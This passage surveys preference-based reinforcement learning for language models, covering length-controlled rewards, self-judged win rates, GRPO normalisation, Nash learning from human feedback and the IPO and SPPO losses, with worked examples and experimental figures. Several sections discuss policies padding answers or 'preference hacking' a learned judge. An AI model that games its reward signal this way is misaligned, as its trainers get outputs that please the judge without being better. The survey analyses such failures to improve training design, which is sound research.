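adjustment = 0.5 × (wᵢ − average w), where wᵢ = 1 − (lengthᵢ − shortest)/(longest − shortest).

It applies this length adjustment separately to the reasoning and to the final answer. For three reasoning traces of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, the adjustments are +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29. They always add up to zero, so they don't change the group's average reward. To avoid rewarding short, poor answers, the shortest trace and the shortest answer each earn a further 0.5 only if the response's base reward reaches the 80th percentile of the group.

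NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. One weakness is that the longest and shortest traces always end up 0.5 apart, even if one has 1,010 tokens and the other has 1,000.

### Self-judged answers and a matrix of preferences

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has the policy judge its own answers, so it needs no separate comparison model. The policy judges each pair several times, half the time in each order, and an answer's reward is its share of wins. This follows the Copeland method, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat.

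A second reward trains the policy as a judge. The policy gets +1 for a verdict that agrees with the ranking from all the verdicts together and −1 for one that disagrees. This encourages consistency, but it also rewards a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer answer.

Ou and colleagues therefore control for length. They discard any comparison in which the winner's length differs from the loser's by more than 20%. They multiply each remaining win by the loser's length divided by the winner's, so a 900-token answer that beats a 1,000-token one gets 1.11 wins. Discarded comparisons still count in the total they divide by, so an answer 30% longer than all its rivals scores zero even if it beats every one of them.

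Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers) rose from 52.4% to 59.9% after a few dozen training steps. The best of the other self-training methods tested reached 54.7%.

Hong and colleagues, whose long-reasoning comparison model is described above, skip the win rate and calculate advantages directly from a matrix of preferences. The entry dᵢⱼ is positive if answer i is better than answer j, and dⱼᵢ = −dᵢⱼ. Its size is a preference strength from 1 to 3. If the model gives only a winner, the size is 1 divided by the length of its reasoning, because long deliberation often indicates a close call. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage is

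Aᵢ = (sum of row i) / √(N/(2(N − 1)) × sum of all squared entries).

If every entry in the matrix were the difference between two scores, the formula would give GRPO's usual advantage, with N − 1 instead of N in the standard deviation. But real verdicts can contradict each other, and the formula then shrinks the update. For example, suppose there are four answers and every preference has strength 1. If the verdicts form a consistent ranking, the advantages are 1.06, 0.35, −0.35 and −1.06. If they contain cycles that leave two answers with two wins each and two with one, the advantages are only 0.35 and −0.35, whereas normalising the win rates in the usual way would give 1 and −1. The matrix formula handles this case better because its denominator also includes the verdicts that cancel out.

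In a test with groups of four answers, this method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 31.6%, compared with 27.5% for training on a scalar model's scores. Comparison models with short reasoning did about as well, at 31.7% and 31.9%. The raw win rate rose much more, from 33.1% to 47.2%, but the answers were about 23% longer. Hong and colleagues didn't convert the scalar model's scores into win rates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pairwise reward from that of a better judge.

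### Why the average win rate never moves

A policy's average reward against itself is always 1/2, and for the same reason the win rates within each group average exactly 1/2. This holds however well or badly the policy writes, so the average reward stays flat throughout training. Yang, Chen and colleagues warn that tournament rewards can't show whether training has converged, and they rely on outside tests instead.

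For the same reason, a flaw shared by all 16 answers, such as a false claim, doesn't lower the reward for any of them. If they all contain the same padding, it no longer helps any of them win, but the group has no leaner answer for the update to favour.

A reward can be useful for training even if its average can't rise. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The gradient of the group's average win rate is zero, but GRPO doesn't follow that gradient. It raises the probability of each answer that beats the others, as in a zero-sum tournament.

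They show that subtracting the group mean weakens other rewards that depend on the group. An answer that differs from the others in its group also raises their diversity bonuses, which raises the mean subtracted from its own reward. A pairwise diversity bonus loses all its weight in groups of two and keeps only 3/7 of it in groups of eight.

Win rates avoid this problem. Subtracting their mean is the same as subtracting a constant, because the mean is always 1/2. So the expected update, before any division by the standard deviation, trains the policy to beat its current self. Gao and colleagues' proposed correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with what it adds to the group's total reward. It gives every answer an advantage of zero when the rewards are pure win rates. A developer who wants both a win rate and a diversity bonus should therefore apply the correction only to the bonus.

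### What dividing by the standard deviation does to a bound

The table shows GRPO's normalised advantages for four answers with scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 9.00. The first column of advantages uses the scores themselves. The second uses each answer's number of wins when the judge always picks the higher score. The third uses each answer's average win probability under Bradley–Terry.

| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from counted wins | Advantage from averaged probabilities |
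|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −0.59 |
| 3.01 | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| 3.02 | −0.57 | 0.45 | −0.57 |
| 9.00 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 1.73 |

Counting wins reduces the outlier's effect, but it also turns trivial score gaps into large ones. The answers that score 3.00 and 3.02 are practically equal, yet the update pushes the first down hard and the second up.

Averaging the probabilities changes little. The top answer's win rate is 0.9975 and the others' are about 0.33, so the group still consists of one outlier and a tight cluster. The bound caps the outlier's reward, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.29 brings its advantage back to 1.73, the largest possible in a group of four for any reward.

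Now suppose the scores are 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. Scores and counted wins give identical advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and averaged probabilities give the same to two decimal places. But the averaged probabilities range only from 0.495 to 0.505, so the four answers are nearly tied. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the largest advantage would be 0.005, a hundredth of the 0.50 that the outlier would get in the first group. Dividing changes these advantages to 1.34 and 1.73.

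Because real judges are noisy, counting wins works worse when answers are close in quality. Comparing every pair among four equally good answers gives six wins, an average of 1.5 each, so the answers can't all have the same number. The same is true of any even-sized group with one verdict per pair and no draws. The standard deviation is then never zero, and GRPO turns random verdicts into full-sized advantages. With a fixed reference, a group with identical verdicts produces no update.

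Counting wins limits the effect of outliers in large groups if the verdicts form a consistent ranking. The best of 16 answers then gets an advantage of 1.63, whereas an extreme score could give it 3.87.

Song and colleagues found that a bounded reward worked badly with group normalisation when they trained a reward model by reinforcement learning. The model scored the chosen and rejected answers in each human-labelled pair several times. In one version, the reward for each of the chosen answer's scores was σ(its lead over a rejected answer's score), averaged over all the rejected answer's scores. They then normalised these rewards within the group. The spread of the scores kept growing until training collapsed.

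Counting wins instead made training more stable. A counted win stops rising once the order is right, but σ keeps rising slightly as a lead grows, and the division in the normalisation scales those gains back up. The bound can't explain the difference in stability, because both rewards lie between 0 and 1. This experiment trained a judge, not a policy that answers prompts, but the normalisation works the same way in both.

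The division can also change the model's final probabilities. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to choose among four options, with a diversity bonus and four samples per prompt. Their theory predicts that the best option would end up with a probability of 87.5% without the division, but with the division it settled at 69.5%.

Drawing opponents from the group weakens saturation even before any rescaling. In the earlier example, four answers had scores that led a fixed reference by 0, 2, 4 and 8, and the answers leading by 4 and 8 earned nearly equal rewards against that reference. When the four are compared with each other instead, the 4-point and 8-point answers have average win rates of 0.63 and 0.99, because the 8-point answer beats the 4-point one 98% of the time. After normalisation, their advantages are 0.36 and 1.40, much closer to the 0.17 and 1.52 from raw scores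 than to the 0.70 and 0.79 from probabilities against the reference. If the 8-point answer is a padded copy of the 4-point one, group opponents restore most of the incentive to pad.

After the division, only the relative spacing of the rewards within the group matters. A developer can instead subtract 1/2 and skip the division, as Munos and colleagues do, so that the bound on the reward also limits the update. The advantage from the win rate then can't exceed 1/2 in size, and when the win rate is an average of probabilities, a group of nearly equal answers barely changes the policy.

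## Training against the policy itself: Nash learning from human feedback

Rewarding answers for beating the policy's other answers trains the policy to beat its current version. If preferences form a cycle, each new version can beat the last and the policy can still end up where it began. Munos and colleagues therefore define the goal of training separately from the steps towards it, as a policy that no other policy beats. They call this approach Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF).

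### A policy that no other policy beats

The objective is

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the average preference probability when π and π′ each write one answer to the same prompt. In words, the trainer wants the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible.

The highest win rate v that π can guarantee against every opponent is exactly 1/2, because the game is symmetric. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that π still gets v if the opponent chooses first. But the opponent is then in π's original position, so it secures v for itself and leaves 1 − v for π. Hence v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2. A policy that reaches this value wins at least half the time against every opponent. If both players use it, neither gains by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

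When one answer beats every other more than half the time (a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when no such answer exists, the policy has to mix several. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy then gives A one-sixth of the time, B one-sixth, and C two-thirds. Against that mixture, each answer wins exactly half its comparisons.

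### From dueling bandits to self-play

The idea predates its use on language models. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which one wins. A search engine does this when it interleaves two rankings of the same results and observes how users respond. Most early algorithms assumed that a Condorcet winner existed. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped this assumption and proposed the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half its duels against every other policy. One always exists, by the argument above, and it remains a winner when copies of an existing action are added. Adding copies can change which action has the highest average win rate. To find a von Neumann winner, they ran two learning algorithms against each other.

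Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one learner is enough. Two learners that start from the same policy face mirror images of the same problem, so they make the same update and stay identical. The trainer can therefore keep a single policy and reward each sampled attempt with its share of wins against the others. Their algorithm is called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). SPPO is a different method, based on regression, with the same full name.

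Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated control tasks, not on language models. In one test, each of three groups of raters had consistent preferences, but the pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium, while training on a continually updated reward model settled on a single option. When random errors flipped some of the comparisons in the control tasks, SPO did as well as reward-model training on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues suspect that fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise.

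SPO saved computation by comparing each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. This doesn't work for language models, because two answers must address the same prompt to be compared. *REBEL* (2024) describes the obvious adaptation, which is to sample at least two answers per prompt, much like the group comparisons in GRPO.

### Why plain self-play goes in circles

The simplest self-play update multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

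π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · e^(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

The step size η sets how fast the policy changes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose η is 1 and the policy starts at (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) for rock, paper and scissors. Against this policy, rock wins 50% of the time (counting a tie as half a win), paper 62.5% and scissors 37.5%. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by e^0.5, e^0.625 and e^0.375 and rescaling gives about (0.50, 0.28, 0.22). The table continues from there and lists the best move against each policy.

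| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | paper | 63% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | paper | 64% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.17 | paper | 62% |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.23 | scissors | 67% |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.45 | scissors | 64% |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.62 | rock | 72% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | rock | 68% |
| 24 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.17 | paper | 76% |

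The policy favours rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again, each time by more, so it is spiralling away from the equilibrium. Subtracting 1/2 from each move's win rate makes no difference after rescaling, and the three adjusted rewards add up to zero. Multiplying the probabilities by the exponentials of these rewards therefore leaves the product of the three probabilities unchanged. But the new values add up to slightly more than 1, so rescaling shrinks all three and the product falls with every update. It drops from 0.031 to 0.017 over these 24 updates, while the equilibrium has the highest possible product, 1/27 or 0.037. With a smaller step, the policy still drifts away, but more slowly.

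The average of the policies does much better. Over the 25 policies from the start to update 24, it is (0.34, 0.31, 0.35), and the best reply, rock, beats it only 52% of the time. The SPO theorem guarantees this average-iterate convergence. With suitably small steps, the average policy gets arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

Developers want last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. To deploy the average of the policies from training, a developer would have to store every intermediate language model and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the models' weights takes much less storage, but a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the averaged network may not behave like the average policy.

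### How Nash-MD stops the spiral

Munos and colleagues first add a KL penalty for each player:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ),

where μ is the starting model. This game has exactly one equilibrium, π*, known in game theory as a quantal response equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes. It satisfies

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

Since P lies between 0 and 1, the equilibrium can't change the odds between two answers by more than a factor of e^(1/τ). At τ = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used for language models, it is about 10^54, so the bound on the reward hardly restrains the policy by itself.

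The penalty also weakens the guarantee that no policy beats π* more than half the time. Another policy π′ can beat π* with probability up to 1/2 + τ[KL(π′ ‖ μ) − KL(π* ‖ μ)]. In rock-paper-scissors with τ = 0.1 and μ = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), the equilibrium is about (0.35, 0.37, 0.28), and always playing paper beats it 53% of the time.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent), has two steps. It first mixes the current policy with the starting model:

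π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).

This is a geometric mixture, a weighted average of log-probabilities instead of probabilities. The second step is the multiplicative update from before, but it starts from the mixture and also uses the mixture as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) · e^(η P(y ≻ π_t^μ)).

The proof of convergence tracks the distance KL(π* ‖ π_t) through these steps. Mixing gives

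KL(π* ‖ π_t^μ) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ητ [KL(π* ‖ μ) − KL(π_t^μ ‖ μ)].

The multiplicative update then gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_t^μ) + η [1/2 − P(π* ≻ π_t^μ)] + 2η².

When the two inequalities are combined, the KL terms in the first bracket join the preference in the second to make η [1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ π_t^μ)]. This can't be positive, because π* wins at least half the time in the penalised game. What remains is

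KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The cancellation explains the unusual opponent. The KL terms come from the mixture, so the preference must be against the mixture too. With a step size that shrinks as η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), induction gives the final bound after T updates:

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

In the rock-paper-scissors example with τ = 0.1 and a fixed step of 1, Nash-MD spirals inwards and settles at the penalised equilibrium. Most of the damping comes from the penalty. Near the centre, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 6.3% per update when the opponent is the mixture and about 5.5% when it is the current policy.

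The bound is loose at realistic settings. For τ = 0.008 it equals 125,000/(T+1), which is still 12.5 after 10,000 updates. The starting model is at most 1/(2τ) = 62.5 from the equilibrium, so for about the first 2,000 updates the bound is no tighter than the limit that holds without training.

### Sampling the mixture one token at a time

The exact mixture assigns probabilities to whole answers, and computing them would require summing over every possible answer. Munos and colleagues approximate it one token at a time. At each step, they run both models, average their log-probabilities with weights 1 − β and β, and sample the next token from the result.

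Mixing the two models token by token gives a different distribution from the exact mixture. Suppose each model opens with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. After "Yes", they agree on how to continue. After "No", one model chooses the first of two continuations 90% of the time and the other chooses it 10% of the time. With β = 1/2, the exact mixture opens with "Yes" 62.5% of the time, because it lowers the probability of openings that lead to disagreement. The token-by-token version sets the probability of each opening without accounting for what follows, so it opens with "Yes" half the time. Munos and colleagues leave the size of this effect to later work.

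The neural version, Nash-MD-PG (for policy gradient), also departs from the theory by taking one gradient step where the theorem assumes an exact solution to each update, and by setting β separately instead of tying it to η and τ. A variant, Nash-EMA, uses a moving average of the policy's past weights as the opponent. It stores only one extra model, but it relies on the averaged weights behaving like an average policy.

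### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tried these algorithms on TL;DR, a data set of posts and summaries. They trained a preference model and a scalar reward model of the same size, about 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model's accuracy on held-out comparisons peaked at about 78% and the reward model's at 76%. All policies started from the same fine-tuned model and trained for 10,000 steps. They then used PaLM 2 Large, a larger Google model, to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

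| Weight of the starting model in the opponent (β) | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (starting model only) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy that trained only against the starting model beat it 94.3% of the time, the lowest rate in the table, and won only 14.8% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", meaning that the policy overfitted to the preference model's verdicts on that opponent. But a policy that had exploited the preference model should have done well by that model's own measure. Under the penalised preference used in training, this policy scored 93.3% against the starting model, while self-play scored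 98.1%. These numbers fit better with the explanation that the reward signal faded because the opponent was weak and fixed.

Self-play roughly tied with RLHF, and the best mixture reached a win rate of 59.8%. The decline from β = 0.5 to β = 1 is large and steady. The ranking of the smaller values is much less certain, since the win rate falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%, and each figure comes from one training run. The final policies from Nash-EMA did worse, at 46.8% and 32.0%. Using the averaged weights instead raised these to 47.7% and 51.0%.

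Munos and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and don't claim that NLHF is better than RLHF. The two methods learned from different models of human preference, so the quality of those models affects the result. The team also didn't tune each algorithm separately, and they used a language model in place of human judges. The mathematical review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still cites the 59.8%.

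The results also provide little evidence that ranking the policies required game theory. The best mixture beat all 13 other policies in the full comparison, so it was a Condorcet winner among them. Among the lower-ranked policies, RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat one of the Nash-EMA policies, and that policy beat RLHF, but all three margins in this cycle are about one percentage point and within the error.

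### Cheaper updates and moving anchors

Sampling from the mixture is slow because both models have to run for every token. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces INPO, an algorithm that samples two answers from the current policy instead. A judge picks the better answer, and INPO adjusts the policy so that the log-odds of the winner over the loser, relative to an anchor, are close to η/2. The anchor is the same geometric mixture as in Nash-MD, but INPO only needs the ratio of the anchor's probabilities for the two answers, and the normalizing sum over all possible answers cancels out of that ratio. INPO also doesn't need to estimate any answer's win rate.

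INPO uses the current policy as the opponent, and its last policy converges at the rate 32C²/(τ²(T+1)), where C is at least 1. This bound is at least four times as loose as the Nash-MD bound. The proof also assumes that every answer's probability stays within a fixed factor of its probability under the starting model. Starting from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.8% on Arena-Hard, at least 27.7% better in relative terms than earlier online methods. These scores don't measure how close the policy is to an equilibrium.

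Nash-MD and INPO both aim for the equilibrium of the penalised game, which other policies can beat. Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) and COMAL aim for the equilibrium of the original game by periodically replacing the anchor with the latest policy. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the first round ended at (0.35, 0.37, 0.28). With that as the new anchor, the next round ends at about (0.32, 0.35, 0.33), and the best reply wins 51% of the time instead of 53%. Once the policy and its anchor coincide, the penalty's gradient is zero, so the policy is an equilibrium of the original game. However, replacing the anchor also removes the policy's tie to the starting model, and the preference model is most reliable on answers close to the starting model's.

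### Looking one step ahead

An extragradient method takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates for the actual update. In a cycle, the update therefore accounts for where the opponent is heading. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, proved that with exact win rates the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update. This geometric convergence, which papers in the field call linear, is eventually much faster than 1/T.

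The experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with each algorithm for ten epochs and kept the two best checkpoints. EGPO's checkpoints beat the starting model 76.9% and 77.4% of the time, while Nash-MD reached 72.9% and MPO 71.9%. In direct comparisons, EGPO won 51–53% of the time against MPO and 53–56% against Nash-MD. The model that judged these comparisons also supplied the training preferences, so the experiment tests how well each algorithm optimises for a given judge but can't detect whether it exploits that judge.

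The policy-gradient version of Nash-MD won only 55% of comparisons with the starting model, nearly 18 points less than a version that Zhou and colleagues wrote as a regression loss. An algorithm's implementation can evidently matter more than the equilibrium theorem behind it. MPO beat Nash-MD directly but had a lower win rate against the starting model. Zhou and colleagues describe the preferences as non-transitive for this reason, but the results don't form a cycle, since both algorithms beat the starting model. Policies that mix answers can produce this pattern even when each answer has a consistent score.

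Optimistic methods get a similar effect with less computation by extrapolating from the last two sets of win rates. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) uses this approach to improve the convergence of the average policy from 1/√T to 1/T. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a related optimistic update, the last policy converges geometrically to the original equilibrium after an initial phase, provided that some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. Every answer, including gibberish, must then win exactly half the time against that equilibrium. This condition holds in rock-paper-scissors but can't realistically be expected to hold for free-form text.

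### Other penalties and a second anchor

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, keep ordinary self-play but add a penalty to the loss, which the developer can choose. They argue that self-play without a penalty, as in many methods, over-optimises an inaccurate preference model. Their results support this. Adding tuned penalties to SPPO raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.4% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 38.8% to 43.7% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The penalties helped even though SPPO's reward was already a probability, bounded between 0 and 1.

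The choice of penalty also affected the results. The usual KL penalty, averaged over the policy's own answers, raised the raw win rate. Forward KL, which is averaged over the starting model's answers and penalizes the policy for dropping any of them, made responses shorter. A combination of the two worked best with Mistral. The convergence theorem requires the penalty to curve at least as strongly as the usual KL penalty. Forward KL alone doesn't do so where the policy has made answers more likely than they were in the starting model, but the combination can.

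Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse policies with shared parameters, as in a neural network, instead of a separate adjustable probability for every answer. Their proof that plain self-play converges in this setting requires a strong enough KL penalty. They address this by adding a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. Their practical algorithm, Nash Prox, uses a slowly updated copy of the policy as that recent version.

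The Nash Prox experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with a small preference model and used a separate 27-billion-parameter model to judge the results. Nash Prox won 56.3% of the time against online IPO, which is plain self-play with the usual penalty. It won 53.4% of the time against online DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of answers and assumes the Bradley–Terry model. The gain over online IPO is good evidence that the second penalty helps, because that penalty is the main difference between the two algorithms. But online DPO also beat online IPO, 52.8% of the time, even though online IPO aims for this equilibrium and online DPO doesn't. The stability of the updates may explain more of these results than the equilibrium does.

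Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of the comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take roughly 1,000 GPU-hours with the existing code. The bottleneck was sampling from the mixture for Nash-MD and repeatedly unloading and reloading the optimiser for EGPO.

| Algorithm | Guarantee | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| SPO | average policy approaches the original equilibrium | storing every policy |
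| Nash-MD | last policy approaches the penalised equilibrium at rate 1/T | generating text from the mixture |
| INPO | same, if probabilities stay within a fixed factor of the starting model's | probabilities from two earlier models |
| MPO | last policy converges geometrically to the penalised equilibrium, and eventually to the original one | replacing the anchor |
| COMAL | last policy eventually reaches the original equilibrium | solving a penalised game in each round |
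| EGPO | last policy converges geometrically to the penalised equilibrium | two updates for each step |
| RSPO | last policy approaches the equilibrium for the chosen penalty | tuning the penalty |
| Nash Prox | theory for a close relative: last policy approaches the penalised equilibrium | one slowly updated copy |

### What neural training breaks

Most of these proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for every answer to every prompt, so changing one entry affects the others only through rescaling. In a neural network, an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of similar answers and of answers to other prompts. Tiapkin and colleagues allow shared parameters, but they have to assume that the gradient never becomes small while the policy is still far from the equilibrium. They verify this assumption for simple tables and some well-behaved parameterisations,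 but not for language models.

Even in the tabular theory, the EGPO theorem requires a step size of at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible answers, so the permitted step shrinks as N grows. With 1,000 answers and τ = 0.1, halving the distance to the equilibrium would take about 14,000 updates. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, so at the permitted step size the model would never noticeably change. In practice, practitioners use far larger steps than the theorem covers. The exact version of EGPO also has to sample uniformly from all answers. Zhou and colleagues approximate this by sampling at a high temperature from the ten most likely tokens at each position.

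The theory often assumes exact win rates, whereas a trainer estimates them from a few opponents. EGPO, unusually, has a guarantee for noisy updates, but the noise adds a term 4σ² log(3N)/τ to the bound on the remaining distance to the equilibrium. For single win-or-lose verdicts, σ² can be as high as 1/4. With N = 1,000 answers and τ = 0.1, the extra term is then 80, while the untrained model is at most 5 away from the equilibrium. The trainer would have to average more than 16 verdicts for each of the 1,000 answers before the bound could guarantee that the model ends up no further away than it started. Tiapkin and colleagues' proof for noisy gradients requires batches that keep growing throughout training.

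Several algorithms also define each new policy as the exact solution to a smaller optimisation problem. In practice, trainers take only a limited number of gradient steps on each problem, and the errors can accumulate. Tiapkin and colleagues tested neural policies in a synthetic game where they could calculate the distance to the equilibrium. Policies trained with the earlier algorithms, including EGPO, repeatedly moved away from the equilibrium during training. Nobody can calculate this distance for language models, because it depends on the best possible opponent, so the experiments with Nash-MD, EGPO and Nash Prox compare a handful of trained policies instead. A policy that beats all the others may still lose to an opponent that wasn't tested. A stronger test would be to freeze the final policy and train a new one solely to beat it.

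Even if training converges perfectly, it reaches only the equilibrium of the learned preference model. If the model gives a padded answer just a 51% chance of beating each alternative, that answer is a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty gives it every time. Bounding the reward does not prevent this, since a lead of 0.01 is enough. How far the policy moves then depends on the KL penalty. With two possible answers and τ = 0.008, a 51% preference for the padded one multiplies the odds that the policy gives it by e^(0.01/0.008), or about 3.5, while a 60% preference multiplies them by about 270,000.

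## Learning from win rates by regression

Policy-gradient training must repeatedly generate answers, judge them and update the policy. But the target policy for each update often has an exact formula, which gives the factor by which each answer's probability should change. A developer can therefore store a batch of judged answers and fit the policy's log-probabilities to the formula by regression, much as in supervised training.

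DPO does this for Bradley–Terry scores. In standard RLHF, the best policy is proportional to μ(y)e^(r(y)/τ), where μ is the starting model. The score difference between two answers is therefore τ · h(y, y′), with

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y′)/μ(y′)).

The gap h measures how far training has shifted the log-odds of y over y′. Substituting h into the Bradley–Terry loss gives −log σ(τ h(chosen, rejected)), which trains the policy without a separate reward model.

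### IPO and certain preferences

If a share p of people prefer y to y′, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest when the gap h equals log(p/(1 − p))/τ. When p is 1, no finite gap minimizes the loss. Annotators usually compare a pair only once, so nearly every pair in a data set appears to have p = 1, even if a second annotator would have disagreed. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that ordinary RLHF avoids the worst of this problem by accident, because its reward model never reaches the infinite scores that would fit the data best. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

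They trace the problem to the objective. Under Bradley–Terry, RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a win probability from 0.98 to 0.99 earns as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.67. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the probability itself:

average of P(y ≻ ν) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ).

Here ν is the fixed policy that wrote the stored answers. The solution is proportional to μ(y)e^(P(y ≻ ν)/τ), so for any two answers

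h(y, y′) = [P(y ≻ ν) − P(y′ ≻ ν)]/τ.

A squared loss could fit h to the right-hand side, but the data contain single verdicts instead of win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that the trainer can replace the difference in win rates with the verdict, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, without moving the minimum. This works because h is a difference between one number for y and one for y′, so only each answer's average result affects the fit. It also requires that both answers come independently from ν. Every stored pair counts in both orders, with a target of 1/τ in one and 0 in the other, and the two squared errors combine into

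(h(chosen, rejected) − 1/(2τ))².

This loss reduces the gap once it exceeds 1/(2τ). The table shows the best gap for two equally sampled answers at τ = 0.1.

| Share of people who prefer y | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | no limit | 5.0 |

If one of two answers is always preferred and the policy starts at 50–50 between them, IPO with a heavier penalty of τ = 1 raises the probability of the preferred answer to 62%. DPO raises it to 100% for every τ.

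Azar and colleagues confirmed this on toy problems with three or four possible answers. When the data held one verdict for each pair of three answers and the verdicts formed a ranking, DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every τ they tried. IPO stayed close to the starting policy when τ was large. In another test with four answers, y₄ beats each of the others 75% of the time, while y₁ beats y₂ 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄ and DPO favoured y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win rate. This result is harder to accept, because the exact DPO solution, like any Bradley–Terry fit, ranks equally sampled answers by average win rate, which is 0.69 for y₄ and 0.50 for y₁. Uneven sampling or incomplete training may explain the result better.

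*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for setting the same target for every pair, which exaggerates slight preferences and understates strong ones. Repeated comparisons of the same pair would average out these errors, but most data sets have few of them.

A more basic problem is that the loss depends only on the gap. The proof that IPO has a single solution assumes that ν can produce every answer μ can. If ν never produces one of three answers, every policy with the right odds between the other two minimises the loss, however much probability it gives the third. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same objection and adds that data sets almost always leave the policy underdetermined in this way. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while making both stored answers less likely and unjudged text more likely.

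### Deriving SPPO

SPPO, from Wu and colleagues, gives each answer a target of its own. It starts from the multiplicative self-play update, written here with its normalising constant Z:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · e^(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives the change that the update prescribes for each answer:

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z.

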